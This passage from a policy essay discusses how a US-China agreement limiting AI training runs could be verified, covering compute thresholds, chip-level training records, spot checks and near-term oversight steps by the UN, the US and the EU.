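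### What inspectors could check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the US and China, that would restrict the size of training runs and ban dangerous AI research. Verification is central to the proposal because the two countries don't trust each other.

Large training runs are hard to hide. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is visible to satellites and power companies. If training runs were limited to 10²⁷ calculations, 100,000 chips each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would reach the limit in about ten months. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need 79 years. Inspectors could therefore miss many small clusters without missing a violation, although the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved.

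It is harder to tell what the chips in a declared data centre are doing, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they are working on. Inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared training and check that the results match the records. If a developer used 1% of its chips for secret work, checking 300 chips at random would catch it about 95% of the time. The method requires chips that developers can't tamper with, and inspectors would have to protect the developer's secrets.

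Research on better algorithms leaves much less physical evidence than training runs do, because a small team can test an idea on a few chips. Governments would have to rely more on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect it, as they do with secret weapons research. An agreement that covered only training runs would therefore be easier to verify than one that also covered research, but one side could still pull ahead by finding better algorithms.

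### What could happen soon

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Precedents have taken longer. For example, President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in 1953, and it began work in 1957. Countries might agree within a year on how to report incidents and on a body to assess the evidence, but a binding limit with inspections would almost certainly take longer.

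In the US, the most feasible next step is a law that turns the accord's outside auditors into evaluators who report to a government agency. It would cost little and apply equally to all the companies, without revealing anything to rivals. The main obstacle is Trump's preference for self-policing. But his government restricted Anthropic's models within days in June, and FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that a bipartisan bill has raised the possibility of shutting down dangerous AI systems. If the US doesn't act, the EU could require similar access from any company selling models there.

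A US speed limit that covered internal models would reduce the risk more than any audit, because it would end the race between the companies most likely to reach superintelligence first. The US could adopt one for several months without China's agreement by giving up part of its lead. A longer slowdown would need a verified agreement with China, which would reduce the danger most but is the least likely measure to come soon. Engineers need years to develop tamper-proof chips and test inspection methods, so governments should pay for that work now, while an agreement is still far off.
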